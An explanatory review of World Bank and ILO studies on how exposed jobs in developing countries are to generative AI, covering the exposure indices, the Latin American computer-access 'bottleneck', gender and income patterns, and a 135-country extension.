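# World Bank research on generative AI and jobs in developing economies

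## What does it mean for a job to be exposed to generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Most early research on how such tools might affect jobs dealt with rich countries. Since 2024, World Bank economists have tried to estimate how many jobs in poorer countries the technology could take over, how many it could make more productive, and how much a lack of computers and internet connections would change those numbers.

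Hernan Winkler, a senior economist at the Bank, co-wrote the two main studies with Paweł Gmyrek of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta 2024) covers Latin America and the Caribbean. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler 2026) extends the method to the rest of the world, and the ILO describes it as a background study for the World Development Report 2026, the Bank's latest annual flagship report. Both are working papers, which researchers circulate partly to get comments, and both carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. Findings attributed to the World Bank are therefore those of a few of its economists, usually working with ILO colleagues.

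In this research, exposure means the degree to which generative AI could technically perform an occupation's tasks. It does not account for whether employers would find the switch worth the money. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, the journal version of the ILO's first index, write that exposure and potential "do not imply job losses". The terms refer to occupations that the technology could affect if employers deployed it fully. The ILO explainer *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* therefore treats the national percentages as an upper threshold. Even a job that AI changes a great deal need not disappear. The ILO research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) points out that automation can lower costs and expand demand, which has historically contributed to net job growth.

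People easily forget this distinction. Frey and Osborne's 2017 study of computerisation has more than 12,000 citations. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond complain that many of these citations are used to support doomsday pronouncements, although Frey and Osborne had been clear that they were measuring potential.

### How the 2023 index sorts occupations

The analysis starts with ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. Its codes have up to four digits, and each added digit narrows the description. For example, 2 stands for professionals, 23 for teaching professionals, and 2341 for primary school teachers. The official documentation lists typical tasks for nearly all of the 436 four-digit occupations, usually 4 to 14 each, for a total of 3,123 tasks.

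For the 2023 ILO index, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond wrote a script that sent these tasks one by one to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. GPT-4 scored each task from 0 to 1 for how feasible it would be for itself or a similarly capable model to do the work, and gave a written justification. A score of 1 would have meant that the model needed no human operator, and no task received that score. The researchers then checked whether the scores were stable over time and read the justifications.

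Asking a language model to rate its own abilities is an odd way to measure exposure. The case for it rests mostly on earlier work by Eloundou and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's ratings of tasks closely matched those of 70 AI experts. The ILO brief warns that models may overrate themselves and that their answers depend on how the researcher words the prompt, yet very few studies repeat the exercise with a different model. The scores also describe only what a model of GPT-4's class could do, so the "upper threshold" is a ceiling for that class and not for later, more capable models.

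Each occupation then gets two numbers. One is the mean of its task scores (μ). The other is their standard deviation (σ), a measure of how far the individual tasks typically lie from that mean. As Gmyrek and colleagues set it out in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, the rule has two main classes:

- Automation potential: μ is above 0.6, and μ − σ is above 0.5. AI could do most of the tasks.
- Augmentation potential: μ is below 0.4, and μ + σ is above 0.6. AI could do some of the tasks, while a person remains necessary for most.

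Two invented occupations show how this works. Suppose a ledger clerk has six tasks, three that score 0.55 and three that score 0.75. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.10. The clerk's job has automation potential because the mean is above 0.6 and the mean minus the standard deviation, 0.55, is above 0.5. AI could do even the lower-scoring tasks. Suppose a clinic nurse also has six tasks, three in physical care that score 0.05 and three in paperwork that score 0.65. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.30. The nurse's job has augmentation potential because the mean plus the standard deviation, 0.65, is above 0.6. AI could take on much of the paperwork, but a person would still have to do the physical care.

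The mean alone would not show how much the task scores vary. If the nurse had six tasks that all scored 0.35, the mean would be the same, but the deviation would fall to zero and the job would no longer be in the augmentation class. The model would not be much help with any of the tasks. The index counts occupations with a low mean and little spread as not affected.

Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond called the occupations between the two classes the big unknown. This group most clearly includes occupations with mean scores from about 0.4 to 0.6. Under the rule, it should also include jobs with a high mean whose task scores vary too much to pass the second test. For example, a mean of 0.65 minus a standard deviation of 0.25 gives 0.40, which is below 0.5. These occupations could move towards automation or augmentation as the technology develops, particularly as developers build language models into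 agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

The rule is clear and easy to apply, but rather blunt. It can put occupations with means of 0.59 and 0.61 in different classes, although the 0.6 cutoff doesn't mark any real difference in the work. Every task counts equally towards the mean, whether it fills half the working day or comes up once a month. For an occupation with only four listed tasks, the standard deviation is calculated from just four scores. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond partly addressed this last problem by having GPT-4 write ten typical tasks for every occupation, 4,360 in all, so that they could compare scores from these uniform lists with scores from the official ones.

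The broad result is more robust than the exact boundaries. Clerical work was the only large occupational group that scored as highly exposed. Managers, professionals and technicians scored much lower, which is why Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond expect generative AI mainly to augment work.

### What the 2025 index changed

The ILO rebuilt the index in 2025 with NASK, Poland's National Research Institute. According to Gmyrek and colleagues in *Disruption without Dividend?*, the new version draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's national classification of occupations, whose six-digit codes map directly onto ISCO-08. AI models produced the earlier scores largely alone. They still help, but the ILO and NASK also surveyed 1,640 workers from all the major occupational groups, and experts checked the results.

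Surveying workers ties the scores to how people do their jobs, but it introduces a different bias, because workers may misjudge what the technology can do, out of fear or because they have never used it. The ILO brief makes this criticism of worker surveys in general and includes the ILO's own index among the studies that use them.

The new index also does away with the big unknown. It keeps the mean and the standard deviation, but sorts occupations into six categories, four of which count as exposed. The ILO calls these four levels gradients:

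| Category | Mean exposure | What the tasks look like |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | Highest | Most tasks have high automation potential, with little variation |
| Gradient 3 | Above moderate | Some tasks remain less exposed, but the potential for automation is growing |
| Gradient 2 | Moderate | A mix of exposed tasks and tasks not at risk |
| Gradient 1 | Low | A few tasks with elevated potential in a job that depends mostly on people |
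| Minimal exposure | Low | Some tasks with moderate potential |
| Not exposed | Low and stable | Little for generative AI to do |

Gradients 1 and 2 lean towards augmentation, and gradients 3 and 4 towards automation. The hypothetical ledger clerk fits gradient 4, and the nurse fits gradient 1. For occupations in the middle, the scale is a smaller improvement than it may seem. It now ranks these jobs instead of putting them in a separate category for uncertain cases, but a job in gradient 2 or 3 could still develop in either direction.

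In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler count the Polish data as an advantage because most rival indices rely on descriptions of American jobs. That is a fair point against those indices, but Poland is also a high-income country, and the ISCO task lists behind the 2023 index were at least designed for worldwide use. It is not obvious that a longer and more detailed list from one European economy is a better starting point for studying low-income countries.

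### A measure built on abilities

The main alternative starts from human abilities. Felten, Raj and Seamans introduced a measure called AI Occupational Exposure in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021) and adapted it to language models in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023).

They take 10 applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Crowd workers rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding up the ten ratings for an ability *j* gives its exposure, A<sub>j</sub>. The score for an occupation *k* is then a weighted average over its abilities:

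AIOE<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (A<sub>j</sub> × L<sub>jk</sub> × I<sub>jk</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> (L<sub>jk</sub> × I<sub>jk</sub>)

Here L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and I is how important it is. Both come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 800 occupations. For the language-model version, Felten, Raj and Seamans set the weight of the other nine applications to zero. The new scores correlate with the old ones at 0.979, which suggests that the measure mostly reflects how much mental work a job involves, regardless of the kind of AI. The top of the ranking changed, though, from genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries to telemarketers, followed by a long run of university teaching jobs.

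Felten, Raj and Seamans use "exposure" neutrally. A telemarketer would get the same score whether a language model supplied useful prompts during a call or took over the job. Their measure averages over abilities, so it also lacks the spread of task scores that the ILO index uses to separate the clerk from the nurse. This helps explain why it places so many senior jobs near the top. Judges appear in the top 20 of both rankings because their work takes a lot of reading and reasoning, and the formula doesn't account for whether a chatbot could preside over a trial.

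Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta compared the two approaches in *Buffer or Bottleneck?* and found that they broadly agree, except that the Felten scores rate many more managers and professionals as highly exposed. They chose the ILO scores, partly because they considered such wide exposure "somewhat unrealistic" for many developing countries. That reason relies more on a hunch about the right answer than on a test of the measure. Their other reasons are stronger. The ILO scores cover only generative AI, link directly to the ISCO-08 classification of occupations, and assess individual tasks, which lets researchers at least try to distinguish changed jobs from lost ones.

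The choice of exposure measure makes fairly little difference to how occupations rank. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of graduates in India's labour market, compared the ILO's 2025 index with two US-based measures, one of them Felten's, across 130 occupational groups. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The choice matters more for which workers appear exposed. In the ILO brief's comparison, exposure is much more closely associated with higher wages under the Felten measure (a correlation of 0.54) than under the ILO's 2023 index (0.28).

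### From occupations to countries

Researchers calculate national figures from labour force surveys, which record people's occupations, by adding up the shares of employment in each class. If ledger clerks make up 6 percent of a country's workers, clinic nurses make up 4 percent, and nobody else is exposed, the country's automation potential is 6 percent and its augmentation potential is 4 percent. A poorer country with 1 percent clerks and 4 percent nurses would have an automation potential of 1 percent and the same augmentation potential.

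In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek and colleagues put 5.5 percent of employment in high-income countries in the automation class, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income countries. The gap is far smaller for augmentation, at 13.4 percent compared with 10.4 percent. Using the 2025 index, the ILO finds that 34 percent of employment in high-income countries falls into one of the four exposure gradients, compared with 11 percent in low-income countries. The worldwide share is about one job in four, according to UN News (2025), which also reported the finding that generative AI is more likely to change jobs than to cause widespread job loss.

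Exposure is harder to calculate when a survey records occupations only at two digits, as many do. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) averages the 2025 index's scores for 427 occupations within 40 two-digit groups, then matches the groups to national employment shares. This is simple, but a group that mixes very exposed and barely exposed occupations comes out as moderately exposed, which is inaccurate for both. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta instead calculated what share of each two-digit group works in exposed occupations, using detailed data from the same country when they had it and from a similar country otherwise.

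Either way, an occupation carries the same score in every country, so these figures differ between countries only because of how many people hold each job. The scores treat a bookkeeper in a small town in Honduras as doing the same work as one in Warsaw. For the 2023 index, GPT-4 checked this assumption by producing separate scores for high-income and low-income countries, and the two sets were so similar that the researchers used the high-income scores everywhere. But the check relied on a language model's view of work in poor countries, not on observation of that work. The ILO brief warns that the tasks behind one job title can vary widely between countries, and in *Disruption without Dividend?* Gmyrek and colleagues use skills surveys to argue that the assumption of "uniform task content" inflates the estimates for developing countries.

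The scores also don't reflect workers' access to equipment. An office worker without a computer gets the same score as one who spends all day at a screen. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta studied this problem in Latin America.

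## What did "Buffer or Bottleneck?" find in Latin America?

A lack of computers could be a buffer that protects workers from generative AI or a bottleneck that keeps them from benefiting from it. An office without computers may protect a clerk for a while if the technology can do most of the clerk's work, but a teacher in a school without computers can't use it to help prepare lessons. "Buffer or Bottleneck?", published by Gmyrek and colleagues in July 2024, examines how far each effect applies in Latin America and the Caribbean, where internet access ranges from under half of the population in some countries to more than 90 percent in others.

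The paper covers 22 countries. Most of the detail comes from 16 of them, whose household surveys are harmonised in SEDLAC, a database run by the World Bank and the University of La Plata. These surveys record income, schooling and type of employment as well as occupation, so they show who holds the exposed jobs. The sample contains 900,932 workers. Half of the 16 countries record occupations with full four-digit codes. For four of the others (Argentina, Bolivia, Guatemala and Nicaragua), the estimates rely on detailed data from a similar country.

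### Predicting who uses a computer at work

SEDLAC doesn't record whether people use a computer at work. PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, does, but in Latin America it covers only Chile, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore used PIAAC to work out which kinds of workers tend to use a computer at work, then applied that pattern to the workers in SEDLAC.

Their tool was a logit model, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted it on 112,112 PIAAC respondents from all the countries with public data, most of them outside Latin America. In outline:

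ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + occupation + age + sex + education + national income + internet use + broadband

Here p is the probability that a worker uses a computer at work, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The last three terms describe the worker's country. Occupation matters most. The published coefficients imply that a teacher's odds are about 39 times those of a cleaner of the same age, sex and schooling in the same country. Finishing high school multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and being a woman lowers them by about a fifth. A rise in national internet use from 40 to 80 percent of the population roughly triples them.

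For each SEDLAC worker, the model gives a probability of computer use, which the researchers multiply by the worker's exposure. Their own example is a group of highly educated workers in which the probability of having a job with augmentation potential is 0.23 and the probability of using a computer at work is 0.7:

- Within reach: 0.23 × 0.7 = 0.161
- Out of reach: 0.23 × 0.3 = 0.069

Of every 1,000 such workers, 230 have jobs that generative AI could augment. Of those 230, 161 use a computer and 69 do not.

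The model classifies workers' occupations only at the two-digit level, which groups hairdressers, cooks and tour guides together as personal service workers. It therefore predicts the same computer use for a hairdresser and a tour guide of the same age, sex and schooling in the same country, which is surely wrong. Such errors partly cancel out across a whole workforce, so the national totals are more reliable than the figures for particular occupations.

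### A small buffer and a large bottleneck

Before any adjustment for computers, between 26 and 38 percent of jobs are exposed, depending on the country:

| Class | Range across countries (% of jobs) | Average in the pooled surveys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation potential | 2–5 | 3.2 |
| Augmentation potential | 8–14 | 12.0 |
| The big unknown | 14–21 | 18.2 |
| All exposed jobs | 26–38 | 33.5 |

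Barbados, Ecuador and Bolivia rank lowest, at 26 to 27 percent, and Uruguay and Costa Rica rank highest, at 37 and 38 percent. The average for high-income countries worldwide is 43 percent. Argentina's figure is 44 percent, but the researchers left it out of the ranking because its survey covers only the larger cities.

The paper's summary puts total exposure at 30 to 40 percent and augmentation at 8 to 12 percent, and a 2025 World Bank results page repeats both ranges. They are the same estimates, although "30 to 40" is a loose rounding of a range that starts at 26 percent.

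More than half of the exposed jobs in the pooled surveys fall into the "big unknown" category. The main comparison, in which augmentation potential is several times larger than automation potential, leaves these jobs out. They include many business and administration professionals, customer service clerks and retail managers, and most of them already work at a computer. If even a quarter of these jobs moved towards automation, the automation class would more than double.

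"Buffer or Bottleneck?" found that a lack of equipment would do little to delay automation, because in most countries nearly all the jobs with automation potential already involve a computer. *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a World Bank summary for general readers, says "the short answer is no" to the question of whether low digital inclusion will protect workers.

The paper makes an exception for Nicaragua, Guatemala and Honduras, where the model predicts that around half of the automatable jobs do not use a computer. The data behind this exception are rather weak. The surveys for Nicaragua and Guatemala date from 2014, and the researchers matched them with internet and broadband figures from the same year, so the prediction for those two countries describes offices as they were more than a decade ago. Gmyrek and colleagues call the buffer temporary, and some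 of it may already be gone.

The bottleneck, meaning jobs that AI could augment but that do not use a computer, is much larger than the buffer. It covers 6.24 percent of women's employment and 6.22 percent of men's, or 44 percent of women's augmentable jobs and 50 percent of men's. The second pair of figures differs more because a larger share of women's jobs is augmentable. Applied to the ILO's employment estimates for 2023, the shares come to about 17 million jobs in the 16 countries, some 7 million held by women and nearly 10 million by men. The buffer would cover only 2.5 percent of employment even in a country where 5 percent of jobs had automation potential and half of those lacked a computer.

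### How far to trust the 17 million

The gap also appears in PIAAC data, where people reported their own computer use, so it does not come purely from the model. In Mexico and Peru, jobs with augmentation potential and a computer made up 5.1 to 5.4 percent of employment, while those without a computer made up 8.5 to 8.7 percent. The lack of a computer was therefore a bottleneck for more than 60 percent of augmentable jobs. In New Zealand, the shares were 11.8 percent with a computer and only 2.3 percent without.

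But the PIAAC data behind the model date from 2011 to 2017, and internet use has spread quickly since then. In Peru, it rose from 40 percent of the population in 2015 to 74 percent in 2022. The researchers asked the OECD for the 2022–23 data, but agreements with member countries prevented their release. They also point out that much of the growth in internet use may come from mobile phones, in which case it would not mean that more people have a computer at work. The size of today's gap is therefore unknown.

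As a check, Gmyrek and colleagues replaced predicted computer use at work with whether a worker's household owned a computer, which SEDLAC does record. The estimates changed, but the pattern across countries stayed much the same, with better access in richer countries. This supports the claim that the bottleneck is tighter in poorer countries, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 17 million, since the estimates changed. A stricter test, which required both a computer and the internet at work, produced a larger gap.

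The paper attributes the 17 million to a lack of digital infrastructure, but some jobs don't involve a computer, however good the connection. In Slovenia, a high-income country, the proportions in PIAAC were roughly the reverse of those in Mexico and Peru, which implies that over a third of its augmentable jobs did not use a computer either. Poor infrastructure is unlikely to explain all of those jobs.

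"Buffer or Bottleneck?" treats a computer at work as the minimum requirement for benefiting from generative AI, but this may not suit some of the Latin American occupations it classes as lacking access. These include personal service workers, assemblers and refuse workers. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that refuse companies could use software to plan better routes, but that isn't an obvious use of generative AI, and it would require a computer in the dispatcher's office more than on the truck. The self-employed people whose jobs have augmentation potential include hairdressers, market sellers and motorcycle drivers. A market seller could ask a chatbot for help on a phone. In their 2026 global study, Gmyrek and colleagues measured internet access instead of access to a computer at work.

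Teachers are a far more convincing case, because so much of their preparation consists of reading and writing. In many of the countries, more than half of teaching professionals have augmentation potential and use a computer at work. In Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua, most have the potential but no computer. (The 2014 surveys weaken this comparison too.)

The 17 million figure is best read as a rough count of jobs that generative AI could augment but that lack a computer at work, not as an estimate of how many workers would become more productive if given one. Even with a computer, they could face other obstacles the paper lists, including weak basic skills and the price of software, which costs 20 to 30 dollars per user per month, a lot for a small firm in a poor country.

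### Who holds the exposed jobs?

On average across the countries, the share of women's jobs with automation potential is double the share of men's. The gap is wider in Colombia, at 5.5 percent for women and 1.6 percent for men, largely because women are more likely to do clerical work. The share is also higher in Colombian cities (3.9 percent) than in the countryside (0.8 percent). Across the region, these jobs are most common among people who are under 35, well educated and formally employed, and are especially common in banking, insurance and public administration.

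Augmentation potential is spread more evenly between the sexes and age groups, though it too is higher in cities and among educated and better-paid workers. In the raw figures, women are slightly more likely than men to have a job with augmentation potential. But when Gmyrek and colleagues held age, education, household income, sector and type of employment constant, women were 3.1 percentage points less likely to have one. They were also 3.6 points more likely than men to have a job with automation potential and 7.7 points more likely to have one in the "big unknown" category.

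The reversal probably reflects the sectors women work in. Jobs in education, health and personal services are far more likely than others to have augmentation potential, and women are heavily represented in teaching and health. This seems to explain their small lead in the raw figures. Compared with men of similar schooling in the same sector, women are less likely to have jobs that AI could augment, so the "more equal" distribution of potential gains is less reassuring than it first appears.

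Exposure is more clearly related to income. Gmyrek and colleagues compared earnings in the exposed occupations that already use computers. Among employees, occupations with automation potential mostly pay one to two times the national median wage, and those with augmentation potential mostly pay about one and a half to three times the median. Hardly any low-paid occupations are significantly exposed. Among the self-employed, exposure extends to more lower-paid workers, such as sales workers who earn less than the median.

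Poor workers are less likely to be in an augmentable job, and those who are in one are less likely to have a computer. In Brazil, according to the World Bank's summary, 8.5 percent of workers in poverty could benefit from generative AI, and 40 percent of those use digital technology at work. For workers who are not poor, the figures are 14 percent and 60 percent. This means that about 3.4 percent of poor workers and 8.4 percent of the others could benefit with the equipment they have. Based on occupation alone, workers who are not poor are about 1.6 times as likely to benefit as poor workers, and they are about 2.5 times as likely when access to technology is included.

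Later work supports most of this profile. Garganta, one of the 2024 paper's three authors, worked with a different team on *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America* (Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues, 2025). That study applied four exposure measures to surveys from 14 countries, ten of them from 2022 or 2023. Women, formal workers and young adults were more exposed on all four measures.

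The measures differ for the most educated and best-paid workers. On the ILO's 2023 index and the original Felten scores, exposure keeps rising to the top of the education and pay scales. The other two measures try to account for how AI might complement skilled workers, or for the social and legal barriers to replacing them. On those measures, exposure levels off or falls beyond roughly the end of secondary school. Ciaschi and colleagues suggest that people in the upper-middle part of the income distribution may face the greatest threat. That fits the earnings pattern in the 2024 paper, where automatable jobs pay above the median but generally less than augmentable ones.

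All these comparisons assume that people with the same job title do similar work in every country. Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024 but could not tell which way it would bias their results. Work in poorer countries tends to involve more manual tasks, which would make true exposure lower than estimated, but also fewer interpersonal tasks, which would make it higher. Ciaschi and colleagues tested the assumption by predicting exposure from the tasks that workers in Chile and the United States reported in PIAAC, and found the two countries broadly similar. This is some reassurance about Chile, but Chile is one of the richest countries in the region, so the result may not carry over to poorer ones such as Honduras.

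### Policy advice and the worry about informal work

Gmyrek and colleagues want governments to soften sudden job losses through job and social protection, and to teach the basic skills needed to use the new tools. They also recommend lifelong learning, particularly because women and young people face more automation. Closing the gender gap would take longer because it would require changing the social norms that steer women into certain occupations.

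"Buffer or Bottleneck?" mainly recommends widening digital access. It argues that cables and computers would not be enough, and also calls for stronger incentives to put technology to productive use, such as more competition between firms and better schools. This advice follows sensibly from the bottleneck, but the paper does not estimate what wider access would cost or how much productivity it would add. Wider access would also remove whatever buffer remains in the poorest countries, but the buffer protects so few jobs that this is a weak argument against widening access.

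"Buffer or Bottleneck?" finds that informal workers, who are numerous in Latin America, are less exposed to automation than formal workers. It counts an employee's job as informal if it carries no right to a pension. Gmyrek and colleagues are more worried about formal workers, because those who lose their jobs to automation may not find another formal job, and workers in developing countries rarely move from informal jobs into better-paid formal ones. If automation gradually shrank the formal sector, informality would grow. The researchers therefore recommend policies that make it easier to move into formal work, including online government services that help people register their jobs.

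Whether cheaper AI would push people into informal work depends on how easily it can replace formal workers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a 1 percent fall in the price of AI in a model of a Latin American economy where about half of employment is informal and only formal firms use AI, which they import. If AI can easily replace formal workers, firms want fewer of them, and the informal sector takes on a larger role in absorbing labour. If AI complements formal workers, wages, investment and formal employment grow.

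The concern in the 2024 paper corresponds to the first case. But Montes-Rojas and colleagues assumed a level for the ease of replacement in each simulation, so their model cannot be used to determine which case applies to Latin America. The exposure estimates don't settle this either, because more than half of the exposed jobs are still in the "big unknown" category.

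## Does the Latin American pattern hold in other developing countries?

The pattern broadly holds in other developing countries. Few jobs are prone to automation by generative AI, and most of the people in them seem to be online already. Many more jobs could benefit from the technology, but a sizable share of the people in them lack internet access, especially in the poorest countries. The size of that share is harder to estimate than in Latin America because later studies measured access differently and had limited data for low-income countries.

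### Exposure in 25 countries

Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025), in *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, used labour force surveys of about 3 million workers in 25 countries, which together have 3.5 billion people. They scored jobs with the original, abilities-based Felten index, rescaled so that dancers, the least exposed occupation, score 0 and financial managers, the most exposed, score 100. The index doesn't separate automation from augmentation, so it can't reveal a buffer or a bottleneck. It does show how exposure falls with national income:

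| Income group | Countries in the sample | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | about 62 |
| Upper-middle | 7 | 49 |
| Lower-middle | 12 | 44 |
| Low | 4 | 37 |

The low-income average mostly reflects Ethiopia. The averages are weighted by population, and Ethiopia, which scores 36, has far more people than the other three countries. Rwanda scores 39, but Sierra Leone scores 51, and the Gambia scores 53, the same as Brazil. Four countries with such different scores are a weak basis for generalizing about low-income countries.

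Exposure rises with education everywhere, averaging 34 for workers without schooling and 70 for those with post-secondary education. The pattern for women is less uniform than in Latin America. Women are more exposed than men in Brazil (59 versus 49) and Egypt (63 versus 48), but slightly less exposed in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, probably because so many women there work on farms. When Demombynes and colleagues compared people in the same broad occupation and sector, the gap between the sexes shrank to about half a point in upper-middle-income countries and disappeared in poorer ones. Women's higher exposure therefore comes almost entirely from the kinds of jobs they hold.

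The study also found that about 41 percent of workers in the low-income countries had no electricity at home (51 percent in the countryside and 9 percent in the cities). *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, a World Bank blog post by the same three economists, adds lack of internet access as a barrier, although the paper measured workers' access only to electricity. The economists expect the effects of AI to be "more muted and slower to materialize" in many developing countries.

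That is a reasonable forecast for a whole workforce, but it is of little use for clerks. Most people without electricity live in the countryside, while office jobs are concentrated in towns. Home electricity is also a poor guide to whether an office has it. Researchers need to look at access among workers in the jobs most at risk to find out whether poor infrastructure protects those jobs.

### Exposure in 135 countries

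In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues applied the ILO's 2025 index to 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment. They had records of individual workers for 50 of those countries. Where a country's data lacked detailed occupations, they took the missing detail from a similar country, matched on its mix of jobs, internet use, region, income and population. China is missing, so the results for upper-middle-income countries cover less than a third of that group's employment.

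About 32 percent of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to generative AI, compared with about 15 percent in low-income ones. The ILO's own estimates from the same index were 34 and 11 percent, so the low-income figure depends a good deal on the choice of countries and data. Worldwide, about 17 percent of jobs lean towards augmentation (gradients 1 and 2) and 8 percent towards automation (gradients 3 and 4). As with the 2023 index, rich and poor countries differ mainly in the share of jobs that lean towards automation.

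So does the gap between women and men:

| Income group | Women facing automation risk (% of employed women) | Men facing automation risk (% of employed men) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 11 |
| Upper-middle | 10 | 6 |
| Low | under 3 | under 3 |

Young workers are also more at risk. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4 percent of workers aged 16 to 35 hold jobs that lean towards automation, compared with 4.3 percent of those aged 56 to 65.

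Among college graduates, exposure differs little between countries. In low-income countries, 32.5 percent of graduates have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7 percent in high-income countries. Graduates in poor countries work in much the same occupations as graduates elsewhere. Poor countries are less exposed overall largely because they have few graduates and few offices.

### Who is online?

Gmyrek and colleagues then added internet access to their analysis for 49 countries, which together have 43 percent of the world's employment. Surveys in Latin America and West Africa record whether a household has internet. For the richer countries in PIAAC, they relied on people's use of computers, phones and tablets outside work. Another 18 countries had no usable data, so they predicted who was online with a model similar to the 2024 computer-use model.

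In Mali, 12 percent of workers have exposed jobs, but only a tenth of them have internet access, so just 1.2 percent of the workforce is both exposed and online. Most of these workers probably belong to the richest fifth of households, where 26 percent of workers have jobs that AI could augment and 22 percent of those have internet access. In Switzerland, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them are online.

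The contrast is just as sharp within a single occupation. Shop assistants, who might use generative AI to deal with customers or track stock, make up 6.7 percent of employment in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all the Polish assistants have internet access, but only 4.3 percent of those in Guinea-Bissau do.

Workers in jobs at risk of automation are more likely to be online. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 percent have such jobs, and 72 percent of that group are online. The paper's conclusion describes this as "no buffer", but "small buffer", the phrase in its introduction, fits better because 28 percent are offline. The people whose work AI could most easily take over have far better internet access than Guinea-Bissau's shop assistants, so disruption could arrive before the gains.

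### The office jobs that may never appear

Under 3 percent of workers in low-income countries are at risk, so these countries aren't facing mass layoffs of clerks. Gmyrek and colleagues worry more about office jobs that don't exist yet. The growth of office work in today's rich countries gave many women their first route into decent, stable employment and gave young people a place to start. A poor country would normally add such jobs as its banks, firms and ministries grew, but employers may never create them if software can already do much of the work. The researchers call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which countries begin to lose factory jobs before becoming rich.

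The exposure data cover only the jobs people hold now, so they can't show whether this argument is right. The argument also holds only if cheaper office work would not lead growing firms to hire more people for other tasks. The risk still deserves attention, though the current numbers are tiny, because clerical jobs are among the better jobs in these economies and governments there have little money to support people who lose them.

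### The same job title, different work

All these figures assume that a job title means the same work in every country. To test this, Gmyrek and colleagues used two surveys, PIAAC and STEP, which together cover 46 countries. STEP is a World Bank survey of skills in the cities of low- and middle-income countries. The researchers measured four things people do at work: computer use, routine manual tasks, non-routine interpersonal tasks such as advising or negotiating, and non-routine analytical tasks. The analytical tasks, which are the main target of generative AI, include reading and solving problems that take at least half an hour of thought. In high-income countries, analytical work becomes steadily more common from gradient 1 to gradient 3. In middle-income countries, it is less common and increases less. Workers in the same exposed occupations there also use computers less and do more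 manual work.

To adjust the scores, the researchers first estimated which mixes of the four measures go with high exposure across all 46 countries. They then replaced each occupation's standard score with the score predicted from the tasks its workers do in that country. For example, business professionals might have a standard score of 0.50 everywhere, but an adjusted score of 0.55 in a country where they mostly do analysis at a computer and 0.40 in one where they do less analysis and more manual work. The national figure is the average of the adjusted scores across all occupations, weighted by employment.

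After the adjustment, exposure follows national income much more closely. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall in the ranking, and Japan and Singapore rise. If the adjustment is right, poorer countries face less automation than the standard figures imply, but they also have less to gain.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size is uncertain. STEP and PIAAC use different answer scales, and many STEP respondents skipped questions (an average of 38 percent for those about reading). The researchers therefore used PIAAC to estimate how each kind of task is related to computer use, then predicted STEP workers' tasks from their computer use alone. For the countries that only STEP covers, "fewer analytical tasks" therefore largely means "less computer use". Although Caunedo, Keller and Shin, who devised the method, found that its predictions correlate strongly with the raw STEP answers,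 the adjustment still partly measures the digital divide a second time.

The STEP surveys ran from 2012 to 2016, while the newest PIAAC data go up to 2023, so some of the difference between rich and poor countries may come from the gap in survey dates. The adjustment produces only average scores. The researchers did not sort occupations into the four gradients again, so the shares of jobs, 32 and 15 percent, remain unadjusted.

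### Is a phone enough?

The bottleneck looks far smaller in the 2026 study than in "Buffer or Bottleneck?", but the two estimates measure different things:

| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 16 in Latin America and the Caribbean | 49 at all income levels, without China |
| Index | ILO, 2023 | ILO, 2025 |
| Measure of access | Computer at work, predicted | Internet at home or in personal use, partly predicted |
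| Augmentable jobs without access | 44% of women's, 50% of men's | 15.1% |
| Number of jobs | About 17 million | 66.9 million out of 441.8 million |

The lower share reflects differences in the countries covered and the measure used, not progress. The 441.8 million jobs include those in the United States, Britain and France, where almost everyone is online. Personal internet access is also a much easier standard to meet than having a computer at work. A nurse who owns a smartphone but works in a clinic without computers would have access under the 2026 measure but not the 2024 one.

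The 66.9 million figure is also less precise than it looks. The researchers had to predict internet access in several countries, including India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, and none of the surveys they used for the prediction came from South Asia. The model classified 83 percent of people correctly where the answer was known, but it may be less accurate in South Asia, where it had never been tested. Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap is probably much larger, because they lack good data for many low-income countries.

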